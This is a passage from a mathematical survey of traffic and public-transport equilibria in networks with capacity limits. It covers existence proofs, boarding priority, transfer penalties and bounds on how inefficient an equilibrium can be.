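2. For each road, find the last moment at which a driver can enter it and still reach the tunnel by time 4. Call the earlier of these moments $\theta$, and suppose it belongs to the upper road. Everybody who sets out before $\theta$ reaches the tunnel in time. That is $2\theta$ units, so $\theta \le 1$.
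3. A driver who enters the upper road at $\theta$ arrives at exactly time 4. If there are $z$ units ahead of her, then $\theta + 2 + z/2 = 4$, so $z = 4 - 2\theta \ge 2$.
4. Only $2\theta \le 2$ units have set out by then. Hence $\theta = 1$ and $z = 2$, and everybody in the first hour took the upper road.
5. These 2 units use up the whole allowance, so nobody on the lower road may reach the tunnel before time 4. A driver on an empty lower road needs 2 hours, so nobody can enter it before time 2, when the traffic ends.

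There are thus only two feasible flows. When everybody takes the upper road, a trip that starts at time $t$ takes $4 + t$ hours including the tunnel, and a trip on the empty lower road would take 4 hours. At these travel times, the total is 20 hours for the current flow and 16 hours for the flow with everybody on the lower road. The sum in the VI is therefore $-4$, so the first flow is not a solution. The second fails for the same reason, with the roads exchanged, so the VI has no solution.

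This does not yet refute the published claim, because Zhong and colleagues let travellers choose when to depart and do not allow a tunnel whose travel time is independent of traffic. Graf and Harks therefore add a road before the fork whose limit rises and then falls over time so that traffic can only reach the fork at 2 units an hour. They also make the tunnel slow down slightly with traffic and raise its limit to $2 + \varepsilon$. Up to $4\varepsilon$ of the 4 units can then use the second road. Sending everybody by this nearly empty road changes the sum in the VI by at most $20\varepsilon - 4$, which is negative if $\varepsilon < 1/5$, so the VI still has no solution.

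Graf and Harks think that whether this network has an equilibrium depends on what travellers can do. The flow on the lower road is an alternative only if all the drivers move together. No small group can switch without overfilling the tunnel, so one can reasonably regard both feasible flows as equilibria. The static examples already showed that the VI can exclude flows that nobody can improve alone, and here it excludes every feasible flow.

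### Equilibria defined by permitted deviations

Graf and Harks define a dynamic equilibrium by specifying two things separately, the set $S$ of feasible flows and the deviations that travellers may make. A deviation takes travellers off route $p$ at a rate $\gamma(t)$ and puts them on route $q$, possibly with a time shift $\Delta$, so that those who would have left at $t$ leave at $t + \Delta$. Route $q$ with shift $\Delta$ is an available alternative to $p$ at time $t$ if arbitrarily small groups who leave arbitrarily close to $t$ may make this change. A feasible flow $h^*$ is an equilibrium if

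$$\Psi_p(h^*, t) \le \Psi_q(h^*, t + \Delta)$$

for every available alternative. This extends the Bernstein-Smith idea of shrinking groups to departure times. Since the two ingredients are independent, a permitted deviation may lead to an infeasible flow, as it does under boarding priority.

The corresponding QVI requires that no small step in a permitted direction lowers total cost when travel costs are held at their current values. Graf and Harks prove that its solutions are equilibria if costs vary continuously with departure time and if travellers who may deviate at some rate may also do so at any lower rate. The second condition can fail, as in the even split at the tunnel, where everybody may move to the other road together but half of them may not move on their own.

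For the converse, they also assume that travellers who may deviate during some period may deviate during any part of it alone. Suppose instead that one road takes 2 hours, another takes 1 hour, and travellers may switch roads only if the switch is spread over the whole two-hour departure period. Then no group leaving around one particular time can switch, so it is an equilibrium for everybody to take the slow road. But this equilibrium does not solve the QVI, because a small flow switching throughout the period would lower total travel time.

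The ordinary VI requires more assumptions. Its solutions are equilibria if any deviation permitted at one rate is also permitted at lower rates, costs are continuous in departure time, and every sufficiently small permitted deviation leads to another feasible flow. The last condition excludes boarding priority. Conversely, Graf and Harks prove that, for fixed departure rates, every equilibrium solves the VI if a condition holds for each pair of routes $p$ and $q$. Whenever another feasible flow has less traffic on $p$ and more on $q$ during the same period, travellers on $p$ must be able to switch to $q$ at some time in that period. This condition holds when each route has a separate limit on the rate at which traffic enters it. In the static four-route network, the analogous condition fails for F, since G has more traffic on $s$–$w$–$t$ and less on the outside option, but nobody can switch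 from the outside option to $s$–$w$–$t$.

These results also give a first existence theorem. The VI has a solution if there are finitely many routes, $S$ is nonempty, closed, bounded and convex, and costs are bounded and suitably continuous. Under the conditions just described, this solution is an equilibrium. The theorem does not cover the tunnel, where $S$ is not convex.

### Existence with volume limits

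When capacities restrict the volume of traffic on a road, Graf and Harks use fees to work around the missing convexity. They replace the capacities with a fee of $\lambda$ for every unit of excess traffic that a driver meets when entering a road. Without capacities, standard results guarantee an equilibrium for each $\lambda$. They then take a limit of these equilibria as $\lambda$ grows without bound. If everybody always has a route that avoids overfull roads, nobody pays more than a fixed amount, so the excess must shrink to zero and the limit flow is feasible.

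Whether the limit is also an equilibrium depends on the rule for switching. Graf and Harks prove that it is under two rules:

- Every road on the new route must have spare room when the traveller enters it. This is the dynamic form of the spare-capacity rule.
- The same holds, except that a traveller who keeps her departure time needs no additional room on the stretch that her old and new routes share at the start. This fixes the problem of the full bridge before a fork.

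Besides the route that is always available, the main assumptions are that there are finitely many routes, the limits never fall over time, no road exceeds its limit at the start, and costs and travel times are bounded and continuous in the flow. The theorem covers the travel times in the tunnel example if every road has a positive travel time when empty and a finite service rate. It also covers the Vickrey model, in which vehicles queue at a bottleneck that releases them at a fixed maximum rate.

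If a road's limit falls over time, the road may have room when a driver enters but not while she is still on it. Graf and Harks give a network with two roads, one of which must be empty an hour or two later. The only feasible flow sends everybody by the other road, but drivers could still enter the first one while it has room. There is therefore no equilibrium if drivers need room only on entry, but this flow is an equilibrium if they need room for their whole time on the road. Under this stricter condition, Graf and Harks prove that an equilibrium exists for continuous limits, even falling ones, under somewhat stronger assumptions about the network and its travel times.

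The assumption about an available route also matters. In another of their examples, one group could take a shortcut, but this would delay a second group, which would then enter a road with limited capacity at the same time as a third. The second and third groups have no other route, so the only feasible flow keeps the first group off the shortcut. This flow is an equilibrium if drivers may switch routes only when the whole flow stays feasible. But if drivers only have to respect the limits on their own trip, the first group will switch, and the network has no equilibrium. These drivers are in the same position as the passengers at X.

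The proof with fees does not extend to a dynamic version of the Bernstein-Smith rule, under which one checks for room after the switch has changed the traffic. In a counterexample, the excess on a limited road is $1/\lambda$, so the fee stays at 1 however large $\lambda$ becomes, and some drivers take a longer route to avoid it. In the limit, the excess and the fee disappear, but these drivers still take the longer route. They could switch back without overfilling the road, because a bottleneck before it would hold up the additional traffic. So the limit is not an equilibrium under this rule, although the network may have another flow that is. Graf and Harks leave existence under this rule open.

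Building an equilibrium one departure time at a time also looks unpromising. This works for queueing models without hard limits because later drivers never affect earlier ones at equilibrium. With hard limits, Graf and Harks construct a network whose only equilibrium has later drivers overtaking earlier ones. The earlier drivers would like to take the faster route too, but it was full when they set out. If the last of the 3 hours of traffic is removed, the remaining flow is no longer an equilibrium, because the queue that made one of the routes unattractive never grows long enough.

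## When an equilibrium exists

With continuous costs and ordinary edge capacities, an equilibrium exists whenever the network can carry the demand. Existence is harder to guarantee when travellers compare costs in a different way, when one traveller's switch may push others off a vehicle, or when boarding early costs more than boarding late.

### Continuous costs on a fixed set

The proof for the easy case uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. A continuous map from a nonempty, compact and convex set to itself must leave at least one point where it is. The set $Z$ of feasible flows is compact (closed and bounded) and convex, because demand and capacities are linear constraints. Let $\ell(x)$ be the list of route costs at a flow $x$, and define

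$$T(x) = \text{the point of } Z \text{ nearest to } x - \ell(x).$$

The map $T$ lowers the flow on every route by the route's cost and then takes the nearest feasible flow. It is continuous if the costs are, so some flow $x^*$ satisfies $T(x^*) = x^*$. Then $x^*$ is the point of $Z$ closest to $x^* - \ell(x^*)$. For convex $Z$, this is equivalent to $x^*$ solving the variational inequality (VI) over $Z$.

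On the two roads, if the fast road carries 0.6 units and the slow one 1.4, the travel times are 1.6 and 4 hours, and subtracting them from the loads gives the point $(-1, -2.6)$. The nearest pair of loads that add up to 2 is $(1.8, 0.2)$, but the fast road holds only one unit, so the nearest feasible flow is $(1, 1)$. The map leaves this flow unchanged, because its travel times are 2 and 4 hours and the nearest feasible flow to $(-1, -3)$ is again $(1, 1)$.

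Since every VI solution satisfies the condition on permitted small switches, this also proves that a capacitated user equilibrium exists for separable costs. If traffic on one road affects the cost of another, a VI solution is still a Bernstein-Smith equilibrium but may not be an equilibrium under the other definitions.

### Interacting costs

Smith showed that a user-optimised flow may not exist even if costs are continuous and monotone. Route costs are monotone if $\sum_{i,p} (\ell_p(x) - \ell_p(y))(x_{i,p} - y_{i,p}) \ge 0$ for any two flows $x$ and $y$.

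A variant of the earlier example with a main road and a side road has this problem. One unit of traffic chooses between a main road that takes $1.5 + 2x_m$ hours and a side road that takes $1 + x_s + 2x_m$ hours. These costs are monotone, because if two flows differ by $d_m$ and $d_s$, the sum in the definition is $d_m^2 + (d_m + d_s)^2$. If the two roads take different times, a small group gains by moving to the faster one. The roads take the same time, 2.5 hours, only when half the traffic is on each. But if $\varepsilon$ units then move to the side road, it takes $2.5 - \varepsilon$ hours, so they gain too, and therefore no flow is user-optimised.

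Harks and colleagues attribute the non-existence to coordinated moves by groups of users, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because in this example even arbitrarily small groups gain by moving. There is therefore no capacitated user equilibrium either, although the example has no capacities. The problem is that travellers compare their old cost with a new cost that their own departure has lowered. The Bernstein-Smith definition avoids this by taking the limit as the group shrinks. The gain of $\varepsilon$ then disappears, so the even split is an equilibrium.

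Heydecker's definition avoids it too, because it compares both routes after the switch. With monotone costs, a switch from $p$ to $q$ cannot lower $\ell_q - \ell_p$. At a VI solution this difference is nonnegative for every used route $p$ and every switch that fits within the capacities, so it stays nonnegative after the switch. Every VI solution with monotone costs is therefore an equilibrium in Heydecker's sense, and such an equilibrium always exists.

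### What Kakutani's theorem requires

The standard existence theorem for a quasi-variational inequality (QVI) uses Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to maps that assign a set to each point, because the feasible set $M(x)$ depends on the flow $x$. Suppose that $K$ is a nonempty, compact and convex set of flows, that each $M(x)$ is a nonempty, closed and convex subset of $K$, that $M(x)$ varies continuously with $x$, and that costs are continuous. Then some $x^* \in M(x^*)$ satisfies the inequality for all $y \in M(x^*)$. For the proof, let $R(x)$ be the set of flows in $M(x)$ with the lowest total cost when costs are held at their values at $x$. Under these assumptions $R(x)$ is nonempty and convex and has the continuity that Kakutani's theorem requires, so some flow $x^*$ satisfies $x^* \in R(x^*)$ and therefore solves the QVI.

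With elastic demand, the set of flows that serve the current demand may be empty, as in the earlier example with a single road.

For sets built from small switches, we take $K = Z$. We can add $x$ itself to $M(x)$, as a switch of size zero, and then all weighted averages of its elements, without changing the solutions. The required continuity also holds. Under the capacity rule, the largest permitted switch from $p$ to $q$ is the smaller of the flow on $p$ and the least free space on the edges of $q$ that $p$ does not use, and both vary continuously with the flow. The same holds under boarding priority if we count only the free space where $q$ boards a vehicle.

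The requirement that $M(x)$ lie inside $Z$ fails under boarding priority. When the passengers from Y fill train A, the best permitted move puts passengers from X on board. The result is outside $Z$, so the map cannot be applied again.

Restricting $M(x)$ to the moves that stay in $Z$ would make Kakutani's theorem apply. But the solutions would then be capacitated user equilibria, which include the flow that boarding priority is supposed to exclude.

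### Costs that jump

Harks and colleagues therefore model capacities as jumps in cost. A boarding edge $b$ has cost 0 while the load on the next driving edge $b^+$ is within capacity, and cost $H$ when the load exceeds it, where $H$ is larger than the cost of any route, including the outside options. The cost of every other edge is its travel time. Every flow in $X$, the set of flows that serve all demand, is now allowed, but passengers who board an overfull vehicle would rather use their outside option.

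The costs are discontinuous, so Brouwer's theorem does not apply directly. Bernstein and Smith proved existence for edge costs that are bounded, lower semicontinuous and regular. Because the costs must be bounded, $H$ is a finite cost rather than an infinite one.

The earlier example of a road that charges a toll when its load exceeds 1 shows why lower semicontinuity matters. If the toll also applied at a load of exactly 1, no equilibrium would exist. Below that load, a small group on the other road would gain by switching to this one. At or above it, everyone on the tolled road would pay 3 hours and gain by leaving.

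Regularity is about what a switch does to the cost of the new route. The upper hull of a route cost is the highest level it can approach at flows near the current one:

$$\hat\ell_q(x) = \lim_{\delta \downarrow 0} \, \sup\{\tilde\ell_q(y) : y \in X,\ \|y - x\| < \delta\}.$$

Costs are regular if a small group that switches to $q$ always brings its cost to that level, so that for every used route $p$ and every other route $q$ of the same commodity,

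$$\liminf_{\varepsilon \downarrow 0} \tilde\ell_q\bigl(x(\varepsilon,p,q)\bigr) = \hat\ell_q(x).$$

This is true of the road with the toll. One more group on the full road triggers the toll, and no other small change in traffic could make the road more expensive.

This does not hold for timetable networks. Suppose the passengers from X fill train A, and a faster train B also runs from X and reaches Y before A does. If a small group on A instead takes B to Y and changes to A there, the load between Y and Z does not change, so those passengers do not incur $H$. But if a few passengers from Y also boarded, an equally small change in the flow, A would be overfull and everyone boarding at Y would incur $H$. The left-hand side of the condition is therefore the travel time alone, while the upper hull is larger by $H$.

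The failure seems harmless here because both routes end on the same train, so nobody gains by switching. This suggests a weaker condition that applies only where somebody could gain.

### Weak regularity

Write $\tilde\ell_{p \setminus q}(x)$ for the total cost of the edges of $p$ that are not on $q$, and $\hat\ell_{q \setminus p}(x)$ for the upper hull of the total cost of the edges of $q$ that are not on $p$. One can state the weak regularity of Harks and co-authors as an implication. For every flow $x \in X$, every commodity $i$ and every used route $p \in P_i$, if

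$$\tilde\ell_{p \setminus q}(x) \le \hat\ell_{q \setminus p}(x) \quad \text{for all } q \in P_i,$$

then $p$ satisfies the Bernstein-Smith condition at $x$. The premise is easier to satisfy than the conclusion, because it compares $p$ with the worst cost that $q$ could have at nearby flows. Regular costs satisfy the implication automatically. Harks and colleagues prove that a Bernstein-Smith equilibrium exists if edge costs are bounded, lower semicontinuous and weakly regular. The proof constructs a flow that satisfies the premise:

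1. Approximate each edge cost $\tilde\ell_e$ from below by continuous functions $\ell^n_e$ that increase to it as $n$ grows. This is possible for every bounded, lower semicontinuous function. For a boarding edge one can take $\ell^n_b(x) = \min\{H,\ n \cdot \max(0,\ x_{b^+} - c_{b^+})\}$, a charge that rises steeply once the vehicle is overfull.
2. For each $n$, take a Wardrop equilibrium $x^n$ for the costs $\ell^n_e$, with no capacities. It exists by Brouwer's theorem.
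3. The flows and their edge costs are bounded, so along some subsequence the flows $x^n$ converge to a flow $x^*$ and the costs $\ell^n_e(x^n)$ converge to numbers $t_e$.
4. Bound these numbers on both sides. For any fixed $m$ and all $n \ge m$, we have $\ell^n_e(x^n) \ge \ell^m_e(x^n)$, and the right-hand side tends to $\ell^m_e(x^*)$. Hence $t_e \ge \ell^m_e(x^*)$ for every $m$, and therefore $t_e \ge \tilde\ell_e(x^*)$. In the other direction, $\ell^n_e(x^n)$ never exceeds $\tilde\ell_e(x^n)$, so the sum of the $t_e$ over any set of edges is at most the upper hull of that set's cost at $x^*$.
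5. If $x^*$ uses a route $p$, so does $x^n$ for all large $n$ in the subsequence. By Wardrop's condition, $p$ costs no more than any other route $q$ of its commodity. In the limit, the sum of the $t_e$ over $p$ is at most the sum over $q$, and the shared edges cancel. With the bounds from step 4,
$$\tilde\ell_{p \setminus q}(x^*) \;\le\; \sum_{e \in p \setminus q} t_e \;\le\; \sum_{e \in q \setminus p} t_e \;\le\; \hat\ell_{q \setminus p}(x^*).$$
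6. This is the premise of weak regularity, so $x^*$ is a Bernstein-Smith equilibrium.

The approximations are easy to calculate for train A without train B. All passengers from X board, since there are exactly enough places for them and they face no charge. If $y$ units from Y also board, the train is $y$ units over capacity and those passengers face a charge of $ny$ hours. Their alternative takes two hours longer, so $y = 2/n$. With $n = 100$, the train is 2 per cent overfull. As $n$ grows, the excess disappears, the charge stays at 2 hours for those boarding at Y and 0 for those boarding at X, and the approximations converge to the boarding-priority equilibrium.

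Nguyen and colleagues had already used continuous boarding penalties of this kind as an approximation. With their penalties, two 20-place vehicles carried 21 and about 21.5 passengers. The later proof adds a condition under which the limit is an equilibrium and not merely a flow within capacity.

### Why timetables satisfy the condition

For passengers with a fixed start time, weak regularity follows from a cut-and-paste argument. Suppose a flow $x$ satisfies the premise for a used route $p$. Comparing $p$ with the outside option shows that the cost of $p$ is less than $H$, so $p$ uses no overfull vehicle.

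Suppose some route $q$ is faster than $p$ and a small group on $p could switch to $q$ without incurring $H$. Wherever $q$ boards a vehicle, the vehicle either has free space or is exactly full. If it is full, $p$ uses the same driving edge, so the group frees the places it needs. If there is free space at every boarding, the upper hull for $q$ contains no charge, so by the premise $p$ is no slower than $q$, a contradiction.

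Otherwise, $p$ also uses the last exactly full vehicle that $q$ boards, so a passenger could follow $p$ up to that ride and $q$ from then on. This combined route, $q'$, differs from $p$ only after the shared ride, and every vehicle it boards after that has free space. By the premise, $p$ therefore takes no longer than $q'$.

But $q'$ and $q$ start at the same time and arrive at the same time, so they take equally long. Hence $p$ takes no longer than $q$, again a contradiction. The argument does not depend on how a passenger reached the shared vehicle, because the start time is fixed and the cost equals the travel time.

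Only boarding edges carry a charge, so we still need to check that the equilibrium respects the capacities. Suppose a vehicle were overfull, and consider the first stretch where this happens. Some passengers must have boarded just before it, and they would incur $H$. They would be better off with their outside option, so the flow would not be an equilibrium.

Without the outside options, an equilibrium may therefore not exist. Suppose passengers from Y have no alternative to train A, while passengers from X can still take a train that is an hour slower. The only feasible flow puts the passengers from Y on train A and those from X on the slower train. But train A is empty when it leaves X, so a few passengers there would board it, and there is no boarding-priority equilibrium. The VI still has a solution, because a feasible flow exists.

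With outside options, the theorem also covers elastic demand. A timetable offers only finitely many travel times for a given origin, destination and start time. Grouping passengers by the longest trip they would accept therefore produces finitely many commodities, and the same proof applies. For example, if the possible trips take 30, 45 and 60 minutes, someone who would travel for at most 40 minutes is grouped with those who take the 30-minute trip or stay at home.

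### When boarding early costs more

The cut-and-paste argument fails if passengers care how they reach the shared vehicle. Harks and colleagues point out that two ordinary features, penalties for changing vehicles and a choice of departure time, can prevent an equilibrium from existing.

In a small example with transfer penalties, passengers can travel in the wrong direction to get a place, as in the detour Nguyen and co-authors described. Train A again runs from X through Y to Z and holds one unit. This time all 1.5 units of passengers start at Y at the same time and want to go to Z. They can wait for train A at Y, or ride back to X on a train with plenty of room and board A there. A later train to Z has room for everybody.

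| Route from Y to Z | Travel time | Transfer penalty | Cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at Y for train A | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Ride back to X, board train A there | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| Later train | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Without the penalty, there is an equilibrium in which one unit rides back to X and the rest take the later train. Those on train A arrive as early as anyone can, and nobody else can board, at X or at Y. With the penalty, every feasible flow fails:

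- If fewer than one unit ride back to X, train A has room when it leaves X. At least half a unit is always on the later train, and a small group of them would save 15 minutes by boarding at X.
- If exactly one unit rides back to X, each of these passengers would save 5 minutes by waiting at Y instead. The switch is permitted because a small group that leaves the train frees the places it needs between Y and Z.

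The proof fails here because weak regularity does not hold. With the charges from step 1, measured in minutes, $1 + 15/n$ units ride back to X and $5/n$ wait at Y for large $n$. The charge is 15 minutes at X and 20 at Y, so all three routes cost 80 minutes. In the limit, one unit rides back and nobody waits at Y. This limit flow satisfies the premise of weak regularity but not the conclusion. Waiting at Y costs 80 minutes in every approximation, but only 60 for a small group that gives up its own places on the train. Combining the routes as before, by following the detour to train A and then staying on it, gives the detour itself, which costs 65 minutes rather than 60.

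An early departure can have the same effect as the transfer, as it does for the 21 passengers in Nguyen and colleagues' example under the switching-passenger option. The size of the switching groups is not the cause there either. In both examples, a traveller's own move creates the space that makes the move attractive, even as the group shrinks.

### An existence theorem with departure-time choice

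Feng and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists in a priority model where passengers choose their departure times. Passengers' costs can include fares, crowding and penalties for early or late arrival, as long as the costs are positive and continuous. Feng and colleagues also assume that, in any feasible flow, every group has at least one route with available capacity.

The proof starts from their complementarity problem, whose unknowns are the route flows $x_{i,p}$, the highest costs $\mu_i$ and the differences $v_{i,p}$. All its functions are continuous, but the unknowns have no upper limit, so there is no compact set for a fixed-point theorem. Feng and co-authors impose limits, with flows no larger than some number above every group's demand, and $\mu_i$ and $v_{i,p}$ no larger than some number above every route cost. The limited problem has a solution. It then remains to show that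 none of the limits affects it:

- A route flow at its limit would exceed the group's demand, which positive costs rule out by the same argument as in the original problem.
- Some route of each group has available capacity, so its $v_{i,p}$ is zero. The value of $\mu_i$ is therefore at most the cost of that route, which is below the limit.
- If some $v_{i,p}$ had to stop at its limit, a vehicle on that route would have negative available capacity. Consider the lowest-ranked passengers who contribute to the excess. Their own value of $v$ is $\mu$ minus their route cost, which is below the limit, so the conditions do not allow their available capacity to be negative. This is a contradiction.

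The argument for $\mu_i$ needs more than the stated assumption. It uses a route with available capacity at the solution of the limited problem, but the assumption covers only feasible flows, and the proof has not yet shown that this solution is feasible. The argument holds if every group has an outside option without a capacity limit, such as walking all the way, which Harks and co-authors also assume.

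This does not contradict the examples without an equilibrium, because fewer routes count as available. In the original model, a route is closed if it enters any vehicle by an edge with no available capacity, even if the passenger already uses that edge. Feng and colleagues found this rule too strict. In their example, five passengers catch a train at 8:00 and change to a connection with exactly five places. They may leave home at 7:55, at a cost of 30, although leaving at 8:00 would cost 20 and the train has plenty of room. The later departure counts as closed because these same five passengers fill the connection.

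Their refined definition therefore ignores the boarding, dwelling and transfer edges that the old and new routes share. The five passengers can then leave at 8:00, and an equilibrium still exists under the same assumptions.

This covers a change in the earlier part of a trip, but not a change in where a passenger boards. A passenger who boarded train A at X passes through Y on the dwelling edge, while one who waits at Y enters by the boarding edge. Both then use the driving edge from Y to Z, but they reach it by different edges. Feng and colleagues treat waiting at Y as closed because the boarding edge has no available capacity. Harks and colleagues treat it as open because the load on the driving edge would still be within capacity after the switch.

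With the transfer penalty, the flow in which one unit rides back to X is therefore an equilibrium of the refined model, supported by values of 15 minutes for boarding at X and 20 minutes for boarding at Y. These values equal the charges in the approximations. So the limit of the approximations meets the refined model's equilibrium condition, although it failed the Bernstein-Smith test. For the 21 passengers, the corresponding flow has 20 people boarding early and one using the separate service.

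The older paper does not apply this distinction consistently. Nguyen and colleagues describe their switching-passenger option in terms of shared boarding and transfer edges, which is close to the refined definition. When they apply it to the 21 passengers, however, they also let a passenger reuse her place when she would enter the vehicle by a different edge, and only this broader reading removes the equilibrium.

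Conversely, only Feng and co-authors rank passengers on the same platform by arrival time, so neither theorem follows from the other.

The more plausible treatment of the freed place depends on who else wants it. In the examples with 1.5 units of passengers and with 21 passengers, someone else would take it one stop earlier, so the broader definition overstates what a passenger can achieve by giving up her place. But suppose there is only one unit of passengers, exactly enough to fill the train. The refined model still has an equilibrium in which all of them ride back to X and travel for 65 minutes, because the train is full when it reaches Y. Nobody is left to take a freed place, so any of them could wait at Y and travel for 60 minutes. Under the rule of Harks and co-authors they would do so, and the only equilibrium has everybody waiting at Y. This case requires demand to match capacity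 exactly. With slightly fewer passengers, the train would have room at Y and nobody would make the detour in the refined model either.

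## Several equilibria, their cost and the choice among them

Without capacities, all equilibria of a network with separable costs have the same total travel time, so it hardly matters which one a planner computes. The choice can matter a great deal when there are capacities, because total travel time can then differ between equilibria. In the four-route network, flows F and G are both capacitated user equilibria, but F, which leaves half a unit of travellers on the outside option, takes 6 traveller-hours in total, while G takes 1.5.

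### How far apart equilibria can be

If the outside option takes $M$ hours instead of 10, the total time is $1 + M/2$ traveller-hours in F and still 1.5 in G. The ratio is $(2+M)/3$, which grows without limit as $M$ does. The ratio is also unbounded in the variant by Correa and colleagues, where the two totals are $(M+1)/2$ and $3/2$. The long route is strictly faster in that variant, so the unbounded ratio does not depend on the fragility of F, whose travellers on the long route have no reason to prefer it.

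The equilibria also do not form a convex set. At the midpoint of F and G, half a unit takes the long route, 0.375 units take each short route, and 0.25 units stay on the outside option. The edge $s$–$u$ then has a load of only 0.875. Travellers on the outside option could switch to $s$–$u$–$t$ and save 9 hours, so the midpoint is not an equilibrium.

Correa and colleagues draw the whole set for a network with two groups of 2 units each. Both groups can use a shared road that takes 1 hour and holds 2 units. The first group has another road that also takes 1 hour, and the second has one that takes as many hours as its load. Let $v$ and $w$ be the amounts of the first and second group on the shared road. A flow is an equilibrium in two cases:

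- $w = 1$, so that the second group's two roads take equally long.
- $v + w = 2$ and $w < 1$, so that the second group would like more of the shared road but finds it full.

In a diagram with $v$ and $w$ as axes, the equilibria form two line segments that meet at an angle. The total is 4 traveller-hours everywhere on the first segment, but it rises along the second and reaches 6 when the first group fills the road, even though that group gains nothing from using it. The solutions of Beckmann's program with capacities are exactly the first segment, which is convex. Finding the best of all equilibria is harder in general, because it requires minimising over a set with corners like this one.

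### A bound for the best equilibrium

The main result of Correa and colleagues is that the best equilibrium in a network with capacities is as efficient, in the worst case, as equilibria in networks without them. They prove this for variational equilibria, which is enough because every variational equilibrium is a capacitated user equilibrium, so the best capacitated user equilibrium is at least as efficient.

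Write $C(x) = \sum_e x_e \ell_e(x_e)$ for the total travel time. Let $x^*$ be a variational equilibrium and $y$ any feasible flow, for example one with the lowest possible total. In terms of edge loads, the variational inequality (VI) becomes

$$C(x^*) \le \sum_e y_e\, \ell_e(x^*_e).$$

Suppose first that costs are affine, $\ell_e(z) = a_e z + b_e$ with $a_e, b_e \ge 0$. Since $(y_e - x^*_e/2)^2$ is never negative, $y_e x^*_e \le y_e^2 + \tfrac14 (x^*_e)^2$. Hence

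$$\sum_e y_e\, \ell_e(x^*_e) \;\le\; \sum_e (a_e y_e^2 + b_e y_e) + \tfrac14 \sum_e a_e (x^*_e)^2 \;\le\; C(y) + \tfrac14\, C(x^*),$$

and therefore $C(x^*) \le \tfrac43\, C(y)$. The capacities enter only through the requirement that $y$ be feasible. Flow F fails at the first line, where the left-hand side is 6 and G makes the right-hand side 1.5.

Two roads without capacities already attain the factor $4/3$. If one road takes $x$ hours at load $x$ and the other always takes 1 hour, one unit of travellers will all choose the first road in equilibrium, for a total travel time of 1 hour. An even split would reduce the total to 0.75 hours.

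For other costs, the fraction $\tfrac14$ gives way to a number $\beta$, the largest value that

$$\frac{y\,\bigl(\ell(x) - \ell(y)\bigr)}{x\,\ell(x)}$$

can take for any cost function $\ell$ in the network and any loads $x$ and $y$. The bound is then $1/(1-\beta)$. It is still $4/3$ for concave costs. For polynomials with nonnegative coefficients it is 1.626 at degree 2, 1.896 at degree 3 and 2.151 at degree 4, which covers the usual Bureau of Public Roads formula. If travel times are constant, $\beta$ is zero and every variational equilibrium has the lowest possible total.

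Correa and colleagues point out that a variational equilibrium need not be the best equilibrium. Suppose one unit of drivers goes from $s$ to $t$, the edges $s$–$u$ and $w$–$t$ take as many hours as their load, and $u$–$t$ and $s$–$w$ take 1 hour each. A shortcut from $u$ to $w$ takes no time and has a capacity of one unit. In the solution of Beckmann's program, everybody uses the shortcut and needs 2 hours. Now let another unit of drivers choose between this shortcut and an equally fast road elsewhere. If they fill the shortcut, the first group has to split between the other two routes and needs only 1.5 hours. This is also an equilibrium, and it is better because of the same paradox that made closing a road worthwhile in the example with three towns.

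A more important caveat is that $C$ counts travel time but not the charges. This is reasonable if the charges are tolls, since somebody receives the money, but if they are waits, the bound is a poor guide to the time people lose. Suppose 1.1 units of travellers choose between a road that takes 1 hour and holds one unit, and another that takes 10 hours. Excluding waits, the total is 2 traveller-hours, which is optimal. With a queue, the first road also takes 10 hours, so the total is 11.

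### Why the bound fails for timetables

Under boarding priority, even the best equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the optimum. Harks and colleagues prove this with a network that has only one equilibrium. For a simpler example, suppose train A takes an hour from X to Y and another from Y to Z. Passengers from Y who miss it arrive $K$ hours later, while passengers from X who miss it arrive only 1 hour later. In the only equilibrium, the passengers from X fill the train, and the total is $2 + (1 + K)$ hours. If the passengers from Y took the train instead, the total would be $3 + 1$ hours. The ratio of the two totals, $(3+K)/4$, grows without limit as $K$ increases.

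Travel times are constant here, so the VI solution is optimal, but under boarding priority it is not an equilibrium. The proof of Correa and colleagues needs at least one equilibrium that satisfies the VI, and there may be none when permitted switches lead out of the feasible set. If there is only one equilibrium, the railway cannot select a better one and would have to change the loading rule to improve the outcome.

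These are worst cases. How much a real timetable loses is a question for computation.

### When travellers would choose Beckmann's solution

For ordinary capacities, planners usually compute a solution of Beckmann's program. The efficiency bound is a good reason to hope that travellers end up there, but not to expect it. Correa and colleagues give a better reason to expect it. They add a barrier term to the cost of every edge with a capacity and show that, as the barrier shrinks, the equilibria can converge only to solutions of the program. In the four-route network, a traveller on the long route passes two nearly full edges and incurs the barrier term twice, so she leaves that route before F can form. This argument assumes, as the multipliers do, that travellers feel a cost as a road fills up.

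Masuda and Shigemasa (2022), in *Ex Ante User Equilibrium of Capacitated Networks*, reach the same solutions without a charge. They look for a game whose equilibria are exactly the solutions of the program, and find it by changing what travellers know when they choose. Each traveller picks probabilities for her routes, and everyone in the same commodity picks the same ones. There are three versions:

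- In an ex post equilibrium, a traveller knows her trip and her route. She can switch only to a route on which no edge is full, which is the spare-capacity rule again.
- In an interim equilibrium, she knows her trip but has not yet settled on a route. She can change her probabilities as long as her own chance of using each full edge does not rise.
- In an ex ante equilibrium, she does not yet know which trip she will make. She belongs to commodity $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, its share of total demand, and makes a plan for every case. She can change the plan as long as her overall chance of using each full edge does not rise.

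If $x_{i,p}$ and $y_{i,p}$ are the old and new probabilities, the last condition is

$$\sum_i \pi_i \sum_{p \in P_i,\; e \in p} (y_{i,p} - x_{i,p}) \le 0 \quad \text{for every full edge } e.$$

The earlier a traveller chooses, the more ways she has to change her plans within the capacities, so fewer flows are equilibria. Masuda and Shigemasa show that every ex ante equilibrium is also an interim one, and every interim equilibrium is also an ex post one. Without capacities, the timing makes no significant difference.

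| Flow | Ex post | Interim | Ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full bridge before a fork, everybody on the 2-hour road | yes | no | no |
| Flow F | yes | no | no |
| Bridge full of drivers from B | yes | yes | no |
| Flow G | yes | yes | yes |

In F, each traveller takes the long route with probability $2/3$ and the outside option with probability $1/3$, so she expects to spend 4 hours. If she took each short route half the time, she would use each full edge less often than before and always arrive after 1 hour. She can make this exchange by changing only her own probabilities, whereas two separate groups of travellers could not arrange it between them.

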